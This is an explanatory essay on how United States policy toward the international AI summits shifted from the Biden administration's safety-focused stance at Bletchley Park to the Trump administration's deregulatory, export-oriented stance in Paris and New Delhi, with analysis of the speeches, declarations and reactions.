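# How United States policy toward the AI summits changed from Biden to Trump

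## London and Bletchley Park, 2023: the Biden administration's position

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, technology companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) and what governments should do about them. Britain hosted the first on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, a wartime codebreaking centre near London. South Korea held the second in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, and France held the third in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. India held the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The fifth will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to Digital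 Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

The United States has taken part in all four AI summits. President Biden's administration used them to promote shared work on AI safety, a term it understood broadly. President Trump's administration has used them to promote American technology and oppose global rules. It refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025 but signed the New Delhi declaration in 2026. Vice President Kamala Harris described the Biden administration's early position in a speech in London on the first day of the Bletchley summit.

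The AI summits are not based on a treaty and have no permanent secretariat, and each host largely decides the theme and the guest list. The French hosts, for instance, added culture and the future of work to an agenda that began with the safety of the most advanced models. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) described the series as an improvised sequence of meetings in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and recommended giving it a more formal structure.

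A summit usually produces a summit declaration, a joint statement that the host invites governments to sign. No parliament ratifies it, no court can enforce it, and a government that ignores it risks at most damage to its reputation. The wording therefore tends to be soft. At Bletchley the governments "affirmed" and "resolved", promised to act "as appropriate", and left room for differing "national circumstances". Since a signature creates no legal duty, a government signs or refuses mainly to show others where it stands.

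### Harris's argument

Harris spoke at the US Embassy in London on 1 November 2023 and went to Bletchley Park the next day. Her audience at the embassy included the former prime minister Theresa May, technology executives and opposition politicians, according to The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI*.

Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, began with dangers that the summit's hosts also feared. She said AI could enable cyberattacks larger than any yet seen and help people make biological weapons that endanger millions. People often call these the "existential threats" of AI, she said, because they could endanger humanity's existence, and they "demand global action".

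Then she turned to harms that AI was already causing. Her examples were an elderly man who loses his health-care plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition software, and a public that cannot tell fact from fiction amid widespread AI-enabled disinformation. After each example, she asked whether the harm was not also existential for the man, the woman, the father's family or democracy. She concluded that the definition of AI safety must cover the "full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable people.

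Harris's argument uses "existential" in two senses. In debates about AI the word normally refers to the survival of the human species, which losing a health plan, however terrible, does not threaten. But her conclusion doesn't depend on the wordplay, only on the present harms being serious, AI systems helping to cause them, and governments being able to do something about them. A government with limited staff and money still has to decide which part of the spectrum to work on first, and Harris gave no ranking in her definition or elsewhere in the speech.

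The British hosts had already made that choice for their summit. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, the UK government acknowledged that AI safety had no agreed definition and proposed one about as broad as Harris's: preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether to one person or to the whole world. But it limited the meeting to around 100 participants and focused it on "frontier AI", its term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The two risks it chose were misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to other international bodies and national governments. The disagreement was therefore more about what a two-day international meeting on AI safety should cover than about what the term means.

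Within this area of agreement, Harris and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak differed slightly on which threats they mentioned. Both of Harris's examples of threats to humanity involved people misusing AI, and she did not mention loss of control. A week earlier, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak had quoted a warning from AI experts about human extinction and described loss of control as a most unlikely but extreme case, though he added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet.

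Sunak and Harris disagreed more about legislation. Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet fully understand. He proposed to build up testing expertise inside government first. Harris wanted swift legislation. In *UK summit tackles the risks from cutting-edge AI*, an Associated Press report, Chan and Lawless (2023) called the American approach "more hands-on". That is fair up to a point, but Sunak's new AI Safety Institute was to study bias and misinformation as well as the most extreme risks, and Harris named no bill that she wanted Congress to pass.

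### What she asked of other countries and of companies

Harris argued that "technology with global impact deserves global action". She wanted "a common set of understandings among nations" to guide governments, and she promised that the United States would work with allies and partners to apply existing international rules to AI and create new ones. She named the G7 and the United Nations as forums for this work. In a fact sheet on her trip, the White House added that these rules should reflect democratic values, including transparency, privacy and accountability.

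She also claimed a leading role for the United States. The administration intended its domestic AI policies to "serve as a model for global policy", reasoning that AI developed in one country can affect billions of people elsewhere. The Biden administration, like the Trump administration after it, wanted other countries to follow America's lead, but in 2023 it wanted them to adopt a set of safeguards.

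Harris called the voluntary commitments that the administration had obtained from AI developers (fifteen companies, by the White House count) a "minimum" baseline and an initial step. The developers had promised, among other things, to report vulnerabilities in their models and to keep the models secure from bad actors. Harris argued that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing, public safety and the stability of democracies. She therefore asked for laws that would strengthen AI safety "without stifling innovation", and she reminded companies that consumer protection and privacy laws already applied to them.

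In response to the objection that rules slow companies down, Harris said that she and Biden rejected "the false choice that suggests we can either protect the public or advance innovation", and that the country could and must do both. The aim is easy to accept, but this is a weak answer to the objection because she did not say what the government should do when a safeguard delays a useful product. Most disputes over AI regulation are about such cases.

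### The executive order and the announcements

Much of what Harris promised depended on an executive order Biden had signed two days earlier, on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it, as Trump did with this one in January 2025.

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, set out eight principles: safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. It reflected the "full spectrum" approach by addressing both bioweapons and biased hiring tools.

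Its firmest demands on companies concerned the most powerful models. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a law about securing supplies for national defence, to make developers report on these models to the government. The reports had to cover training plans, how developers protected the finished model from theft, and the results of "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, which shows how seriously the administration took the bioweapons risk. In London, Harris described this duty as a requirement to submit safety test results for review, but developers did not need the government's permission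 to release a model.

In the order, Biden also instructed the Secretary of State to lead work on "a strong international framework" for managing AI's risks and harnessing its benefits. This included encouraging allies to support voluntary commitments like those of the American companies, and developing common regulatory principles for foreign nations. Biden wanted to promote safety principles with other countries, "including our competitors". He also wrote that the technologies of the future should be "made in America". The administration did not treat commercial ambition and international rule-making as conflicting goals.

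Harris brought several new measures to London. She announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), a body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology that would test AI models and write guidance. The other main announcements were these:

- **Military AI.** In February 2023 the United States had issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, with norms such as compliance with international humanitarian law, legal review and rigorous testing. Harris said that 30 countries had joined. The White House put the figure at 31 besides the United States and named them all, so its number is the better one to use. Britain, France, Germany and Japan were on the list. China and India were not.
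- **Foundation money.** Ten foundations, among them Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Open Society, committed more than $200 million to causes such as protecting democracy and rights from AI, helping workers adapt to it, and supporting international rules. This was private money, which the administration had encouraged but did not control.
- **Federal use of AI.** The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies are run, published draft rules for public comment. Agencies using AI in areas such as health, policing, immigration or benefits would have to assess its impact, monitor its risks, notify the public and offer people a way to appeal. Biden's order had given the office 150 days to issue the final guidance.

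The draft rules are the part of the package closest to Harris's examples. They would have required a federal agency to offer an appeal if its algorithm wrongly cut off someone's benefits. But they covered only the government's own systems. Covering a private insurer's algorithm would have required the legislation that Harris was asking Congress to pass.

### The Bletchley Declaration

While Harris was in London, the governments at Bletchley Park agreed on their declaration. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part, including the United States and China. Sunak had defended inviting China by arguing that no serious AI strategy could leave out one of the leading AI powers.

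*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not. The countries resolved to identify the risks that concerned them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them. Each would develop domestic policies according to the level of risk, working with the others "as appropriate". They also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. The declaration did not require the United States or China to test models, pass laws or share information.

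The declaration also includes Harris's wider concerns. The governments called bias, privacy, fairness and deceptive content "critically important" and noted that AI was already used in housing, employment and justice. But they pointed to existing international forums for these problems. The detailed agenda at the end covers only frontier AI, so the United States signed a text that followed the British order of priorities.

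According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the United States, nine other countries and the European Union agreed with leading AI companies on 2 November to collaborate on testing the next generation of models before and after release. The governments planned to share results where they could do so safely. China, America's main competitor, had joined the broader statement of concern but was not part of this agreement among US allies and partners.

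Others at the summit shared Harris's wish for more than voluntary promises. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that several participants expected to have to put such commitments on a legal footing eventually. Participants disagreed about which risks should come first, though they noted that work on frontier risks did not rule out work on present ones.

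### Reactions to the speech

Some of the complaints were about diplomatic courtesy. Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023) quoted a London technology founder who thought the American programme undermined the summit's focus, and reported that some British executives and lawmakers suspected Washington of trying to overshadow Sunak. Harris had also invited research groups to a closed-door event at the embassy, so some guests might leave Bletchley early. A British official said more voices were welcome and the government would "obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early".

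Before Harris's speech, people were already disputing whether attention to frontier models draws effort away from addressing bias, discrimination and bad automated decisions. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described this as perhaps the summit's greatest point of contention. Frank thought Harris had given a diplomatic version of what many civil society groups were saying more angrily. Most of the groups in London for the summit had met at the British Library because they were not on the Bletchley guest list.

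Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, was one of the few who got in. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) asked "safety for whom?" and cited Harris's examples of denied health coverage and false imprisonment. Kak's case for the broad definition is stronger than the speech's because it does not depend on the word "existential". A laboratory test shows what a model can do, but the harm to a patient or a defendant depends on who uses the system, whom they use it on, and what checks are in place, so governments have to examine AI where people use it. Kak added that companies' voluntary agreement to testing would stay fragile until lawmakers wrote it into regulation.

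In comments that the University of Oxford (2023) gathered from its experts after the summit, one also argued that uncertainty about future models was no excuse for delay on present harms, many of which researchers already understood and had developed ways to address. Sunak's reason for not legislating on frontier AI, that it was not yet understood well enough, therefore does not justify holding back on something like a biased benefits algorithm.

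The Spectator's *Kamala Harris doesn’t get AI* (2023) argued that people lost their health plans by mistake, went to prison wrongly and believed falsehoods long before AI, and that by dwelling on civil rights Harris had played down a technology that might kill everyone. The first point has some force, since she offered no evidence that algorithms make such errors more often than officials do. But an automated system can repeat one error across thousands of cases, and earlier human mistakes don't make that harm less serious.

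Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, argued in *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration’s Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US* that Harris had conceded far too much to the fear of extinction. He pointed out that even Sunak had admitted that some experts thought the worst would never happen, while Harris offered no such caveat. This is accurate about the speech but less so about the declaration, in which the governments wrote of "catastrophic" harm and used neither "existential" nor "extinction". Castro's larger complaint was that the United States had the most to lose from rules on frontier models, because most of the other signatories had no companies that built them, and that it should have used the summit to win recognition for American standards and for US AISI. He hoped that South Korea and France would plan their summits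 so that safety work did not slow the spread of useful AI, and perhaps even make faster adoption the subject.

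## Paris, February 2025: Vance's speech and the refusal to sign

President Trump took office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit. That day he revoked Biden's AI order through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which also cancelled 77 other orders and memoranda, including some on climate, health care and the federal workforce. Trump justified the cancellations by attacking diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", but gave no reason specific to AI.

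Three days later, Trump signed a replacement order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he called existing AI policies barriers to innovation, wanted AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Much of that work stayed in place until agencies acted. US AISI, for example, still existed when the summit opened.

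According to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), the administration cancelled trips to Paris by officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, including representatives of the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). Vice President JD Vance led the delegation, which included Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan from the White House science and technology office. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and reported no reason for the cancellations, so they are weak evidence of what the administration thought about testing AI models. Still, the United States attended without its model testers, although the summit series had begun with a focus on model safety.

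### Vance's speech

Vance spoke on 11 February for about fifteen minutes. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*, an Associated Press report, called it his first major policy speech as vice president. He opened by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he then made four points:

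1. American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries and businesses.
2. "Excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off.
3. AI must stay free from ideological bias, and nobody would turn American AI into a tool for authoritarian censorship.
4. The administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path", so that it created jobs in the United States.

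Vance's example of ideological bias was an image generator that had depicted George Washington as black. In London, Harris had also complained of bias, but she meant systems that treat some groups unfairly, while Vance meant systems with a political slant. His demand fits awkwardly with his dislike of regulation, because someone has to decide which of a model's answers count as ideological, and he did not say who would decide or how.

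The promise to workers was the least supported of the four. Vance said that AI would "never replace human beings" and that most of its immediate uses supplemented people's work. Even if that was true in 2025, employers may still need fewer workers when a tool makes each one more productive. He promised to provide training, teach AI in schools and include workers in major federal decisions, but he promised no help for people who lost their jobs.

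Vance was open to some international rules. He said that trust between partners required "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI rather than strangle it, and he invited other countries to follow the American model if it suited them. He also promised to work with allies to protect AI and chips from theft and to stop adversaries from acquiring dangerous capabilities. Both would be hard without some common rules.

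Vance warned other governments against buying technology from authoritarian states. He gave subsidised cameras and 5G equipment as examples, and said that such a partnership meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but few listeners can have doubted that he meant it. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model the month before, and China's vice premier was representing his country at the summit.

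At the end of his speech, Vance said that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters". Some of Vance's own worries, such as surveillance by hostile states, were also safety concerns under Harris's broad definition of AI safety.

### His arguments against regulation

Vance said that the loudest calls for regulation often came from companies that already dominated the market. He argued that when one of them asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. The question is fair, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over much more revenue than a start-up can, so a rule that applies equally to both may protect the larger one. But a government can write rules that apply mainly to large companies. Biden's reporting duty had applied mainly to models that only rich developers could afford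 to build. The large companies also did not all want more rules. Adamson and Madhani reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, dismissed the need for further restrictions in Europe while he was at the summit.

Rob Reich of Stanford replied in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) that the charge of protectionism "collapses in the face of DeepSeek's success". This is unconvincing because DeepSeek had shown that a newcomer could come close to the leading companies at a much lower cost, which if anything gives those companies more reason to want protection. A better reply to Vance is that a rule can suit a large company and still prevent harm, so governments have to judge the rule itself and not only who is asking for it.

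Vance gave two EU laws as examples of bad regulation. He objected that the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms deal with illegal and harmful content, made American companies police "so-called misinformation". He said that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, forced small firms to choose between endless compliance costs and the risk of massive fines, and that some had blocked European users instead.

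Neither the GDPR nor the Digital Services Act is primarily an AI law, and Vance did not mention the EU's AI Act, which had taken effect six months earlier. The GDPR example supports his claim that rules can burden small firms the most, though he gave no figures and the law also binds European firms. His complaint about the Digital Services Act is about free speech, and its merits do not depend on AI.

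French President Emmanuel Macron replied after Vance had left. He agreed that Europe should cut red tape but argued that people would reject AI as unreliable if regulation did not give them grounds to trust it (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). If he is right, some rules speed up the spread of AI. Vance had talked about trust between countries but not about whether the public would trust the products.

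Vance also said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. AI does need a great deal of electricity and many chips, but testing a model for dangerous capabilities does not stop anyone from building a power plant, and he gave no example of a safety rule that had delayed construction. He blamed some allies' lack of reliable power on their energy and industrial policies.

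### The declaration

The United States refused to sign the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The statement lists six priorities: wider access to AI, AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, sustainability, and closer international cooperation on governance.

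The practical measures were modest. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya, launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. They reaffirmed their commitment to two projects agreed at the United Nations, a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel.

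The Paris statement contained little about safety. Its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not repeat the Bletchley warning of "catastrophic" harm. In Seoul, governments had agreed to identify the point at which a frontier model's risks would become severe without safeguards, and had hoped to have proposals ready before Paris. Transformer's *Leaked*, an article that published a draft of the statement, pointed out that the draft contained no such thresholds, and the final text has none either.

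The best count of signatories is 58 countries and two blocs, though published figures range from 57 to 61. The French presidency's first list has 58 numbered countries but includes Estonia twice, so it names only 57, the figure in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia, which makes 58 countries. It also lists the European Union and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60, the number in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counted 61 "countries and regional blocs", while Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reported 61 countries. The extra one may be Estonia, counted twice on a list that included Cambodia and the two blocs.

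China signed, as did India, Japan, Canada and Germany. Besides the United States and Britain, four countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are missing from the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Their absence does not show that they refused to sign.

### Why the United States and Britain refused

Reuters reported that the United States "did not immediately explain" its decision not to sign, and Vance did not mention the declaration in his speech. Some observers, including Hallam and the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, looked to the speech for an explanation. Vance's main complaint, excessive regulation, does not fit the declaration very well, because it did not ask any government to pass new rules.

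Press reports on the negotiations gave other explanations. An official from a signatory country who was present for the talks said that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off, according to the Financial Times's *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. The Times's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* reported that the administration opposed the words "inclusive and sustainable" and had pushed to remove such language. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recounted an earlier Times report that the United States had insisted on no references to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.

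Existential risk cannot have been the final obstacle to signing, because neither the leaked draft of 30 January nor the final text mentions it. Both versions mention the environment and the United Nations, and both include the commitment to "coordination in international governance". That commitment makes the Financial Times account plausible, though the newspaper's source was not American.

The explanation about inclusion is harder to judge. Ó hÉigeartaigh reported widespread speculation that the administration disliked the declaration's language on diversity and inclusivity. That explanation fits the attack on DEI in Trump's order of 20 January, but the declaration contains nothing about DEI programmes. "Inclusive" refers mostly to access for poorer countries and broad participation, and "diversity" refers only to the AI ecosystem and languages, although the signatories also mentioned gender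 equality. American officials may have objected to these words without objecting to much of what they meant in the declaration.

The final text is almost word for word the draft of 30 January, so if US officials asked for changes in the last days, they did not get them. Every EU member state had voted to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that a source close to the organisers suggested the organisers had expected the refusal. The administration signed a different declaration in New Delhi a year later, so it probably objected to the Paris text more than to summit declarations in general.

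Britain did partly explain its refusal to sign. A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with harder questions about national security. Taken at face value, this is close to the opposite of the reported American objection, since Britain wanted governance spelled out more clearly and the Americans reportedly wanted less of it. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington and pointed out that Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris.

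Some people doubted the British government's explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, struggled to identify anything in the text that the government disagreed with. Tasioulas thought that Britain was partly aligning with the United States. One person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that it was unclear. The public explanation may be true, but a wish to stay close to Washington would have led to the same decision.

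### How far France had already changed the summit

France had largely taken safety off the agenda in Paris before Vance spoke. In the passage that Transformer quoted from the Seoul agreement of May 2024, almost six months before Trump's election, governments were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit".

Laura Caroli, who wrote the CSIS analysis, thinks the French mainly meant the adoption of AI by "action". Macron wanted to convey optimism and attract investors. He invited more than 1,000 participants, compared with about 100 at Bletchley, and announced commitments of more than €109 billion for AI in France. The organisers promised "a shift from science fiction to reality" in their *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for Macron, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

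Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had removed discussion of risk rather than just giving it a lower priority. Companies' safety frameworks and new security threats came up at events in hotels around the city, and experts discussed the *International AI Safety Report*, which the Bletchley summit had commissioned, in a back room. His disappointment is unsurprising because he had hoped for more attention to extreme risks, but Caroli also found that safety had almost vanished from the official documents and survived mainly at side events.

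Reich attributed the change to French ambition, the movement for open-source AI and the shock of DeepSeek's success. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that leaders were adapting to the American election. That may explain the mood in February, but not the summit's name, which was chosen the previous spring. Vance told the audience that he liked the "deregulatory flavor" of many conversations at the conference.

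The two governments largely agreed on investment. The day before Vance spoke about electricity, Macron had boasted of France's nuclear plants and adapted Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" to "plug, baby, plug". But along with investment, France had replaced safety with the environment, poorer countries' access to AI and a larger role for the United Nations. The Trump administration reportedly disliked these three parts of the declaration. Vance added a direct attack on European law and a claim to American leadership that left other countries mainly as customers and partners.

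### Supporters and critics

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, welcomed the speech as a rejection of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrict a technology until its makers show it is safe. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* argued that heavy regulation of Western companies would leave the market to autocratic governments, whose products would spread censorship and surveillance. The argument is a good reason to weigh the burden of each rule, but it does not show which rules are too burdensome. On the same reasoning, the institute read Vance's criticism of Europe as an invitation to compete alongside the United States. It also called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based", which overlooks how much of his executive order was about innovation and American leadership.

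Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, Richards (2025) praised Vance for moving the discussion from safety to opportunity. The Chamber was open to some new rules, but wanted them to depend on the level of risk and rely mainly on existing law. Richards was more worried about American states, which Vance had not mentioned. Several were considering European-style AI laws, and Richards called on Congress to set a single national strategy.

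Jeni Tennison, who runs the British non-profit Connected by Data, was among those who criticised the United States. She told Computer Weekly that Vance had championed new competitors and workers' voices, "the very things regulation is needed for". This is a strong objection, because governments protect small competitors largely through competition law and workers largely through labour law. In the same article, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute asked who would win without regulation, and gave the example of an opaque AI system that fires someone without an explanation. Vance had opposed only excessive regulation, so her example challenges him mainly because he never said how much would be excessive.

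Other critics faulted the summit itself. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity" in a company statement that did not mention Vance or the American refusal to sign. He wanted the next summit to focus on keeping democracies ahead in AI, on security risks such as help with biological weapons or models acting on their own, and on economic disruption. He agreed with Vance about authoritarian states and the importance of controlling the supply of chips, but he wanted governments to make companies be open about their safety plans. He also thought AI might bring the largest change to the global labour market in history, which is hard to reconcile with Vance's assurances to workers.

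According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign the declaration because it was so vague. Some safety campaigners therefore got the refusals they had asked for, but the Trump administration had different reasons for refusing. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits and a return to existing international bodies because there were so few tangible results. But the French presidency had already announced that India would host the next summit.

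## New Delhi, February 2026: a signature and a rejection of global governance

India opened the fourth AI summit to 300,000 people in February 2026. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, described it as more of a trade show than a policy conference. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation and told the summit on 20 February, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

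Kratsios spoke before the summit declaration came out, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, took his words to mean that the United States would not sign. But Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the United States had endorsed the declaration when it appeared late on Saturday.

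### Kratsios's speech

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) began with Vance's attempt in Paris to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity. He was pleased that the summits had moved from AI safety to AI action and then to AI impact, but he suspected that the change was little more than "cosmetic". His example was a different forum, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which he accused of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". India had changed more than the summit's name, since the words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration.

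He warned that fear could hold AI back as it had held back nuclear power for decades. But reactor accidents caused much of that fear, so someone who wants AI to spread could conclude that preventing accidents is very important.

Kratsios argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" inhibits competition, entrenches incumbents and isolates developing countries from the AI economy. Vance had already made the point about incumbents. The claim about developing countries was newer, but Kratsios's own account of their problems does not support it. Later in the speech he named two barriers that these countries face and rich ones mostly do not, a lack of money and a shortage of technical skill, but safety policy causes neither.

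He also said that AI governance must be local because it concerns "the particular needs and interests of particular people". This argument is persuasive for AI in schools, courts or welfare offices, where countries have different laws and values, but much less so for a cyberattack launched from abroad with an AI model, because the victim's government cannot regulate the model's developer. Harris had argued for global action on these grounds in 2023.

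Kratsios went further than Vance had on domestic regulation. He said that the public's lack of trust and companies' uncertainty about future rules were the two main limits on AI adoption in the United States, and that "regulatory and non-regulatory policy frameworks" were necessary to earn the public's trust. Macron had said much the same about trust in his reply to Vance a year earlier. Kratsios wanted Congress to pass a national framework that would protect children, intellectual property and workers and prevent censorship, and he preferred rules for particular uses and sectors.

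### What the United States offered instead

Kratsios offered American technology in place of global rules. The American AI Exports Program promotes US chips, cloud services, models and applications to foreign buyers, as a package or in parts. He reminded his hosts that Trump had repealed Biden's "diffusion framework", a set of export limits that had put India in a second tier of partners.

The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) set out several additions to the programme. Under the National Champions Initiative, the Commerce Department would include partner countries' leading AI companies in the packages it offers them. A Tech Prosperity Corps within the Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, would help partners use AI in public services. The Treasury was starting a fund at the World Bank, and two government lenders,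 the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, had new AI programmes. The administration also announced a project on standards for AI agents. The White House gave no figures for any of the financing, so the size of the offer is hard to judge.

Kratsios presented all this as a route to sovereignty. He argued that no country can build the whole stack alone and that any country that waits until it can will fall behind, so countries should buy the best available parts now while their own companies develop theirs. The equipment would be on their own soil. "They build it; it's yours," he said. Their sensitive data would stay within their borders, and local firms could adapt American open-source models to local languages.

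The first step of the argument, that most countries cannot build a full AI stack, is sound. Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, had also concluded this, but they advised governments to identify where they depend on others and to buy from several suppliers. Kratsios said that the United States did not want to lock customers in, but a country that buys its chips, cloud services and models from American companies depends on US export policy for all three.

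Four months later, on 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were now subject to export controls. These covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 entirely, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios that the decision made the strategy behind the export programme "no longer relevant" to the people in charge.

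The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), but the damage to the sales pitch may last longer. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) compares that damage to the distrust of American technology that followed Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance in 2013. Kerry was acting commerce secretary at the time. He quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology sovereignty, who called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe.

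How far the objection applies depends on what a country buys. A government that owns a data centre and keeps a copy of an open model can go on using both if US policy changes, at least until the chips need replacing, but it can lose access overnight to a model that a company provides over the internet. So Kratsios's "it's yours" is roughly true of the buildings and servers but false of the most capable American models, which are the main reason to buy American.

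At the G7 summit in France in June, Lutnick proposed to give "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models. *US AI export controls cause furor*, from CEPA, a Washington think tank on European policy, pointed out that access would then become a privilege. That may be better than a sudden cutoff, but partners would still depend on US approval, which limits their sovereignty.

### The declaration

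India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration with a list of 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Fortune's figure of 88 was probably an earlier count. The list includes China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Israel and every member of the G7, and a declaration acceptable to all of them could not have required much. Britain signed, having refused to do so in Paris.

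Its wording differs from the Paris statement on most of the points that had reportedly bothered the Americans.

| | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Not binding, but with a commitment to "coordination in international governance" | Not binding; the word "voluntary" appears ten times and "governance" never |
| Inclusion | "Inclusive" in the title; references to human rights and gender equality | Affordable access to AI for all countries; no "inclusive", human rights or gender |
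| Environment | "Sustainable" in the title; an observatory on AI's energy use | Energy-efficient AI and its demands on natural resources; no "sustainable" or "climate" |
| International institutions | Support for the UN's AI dialogue and scientific panel | No mention of the UN; respect for "national sovereignty" |

The New Delhi signatories mostly "take note" of voluntary projects, which does not commit them to act. These projects include a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of tools for making it trustworthy.

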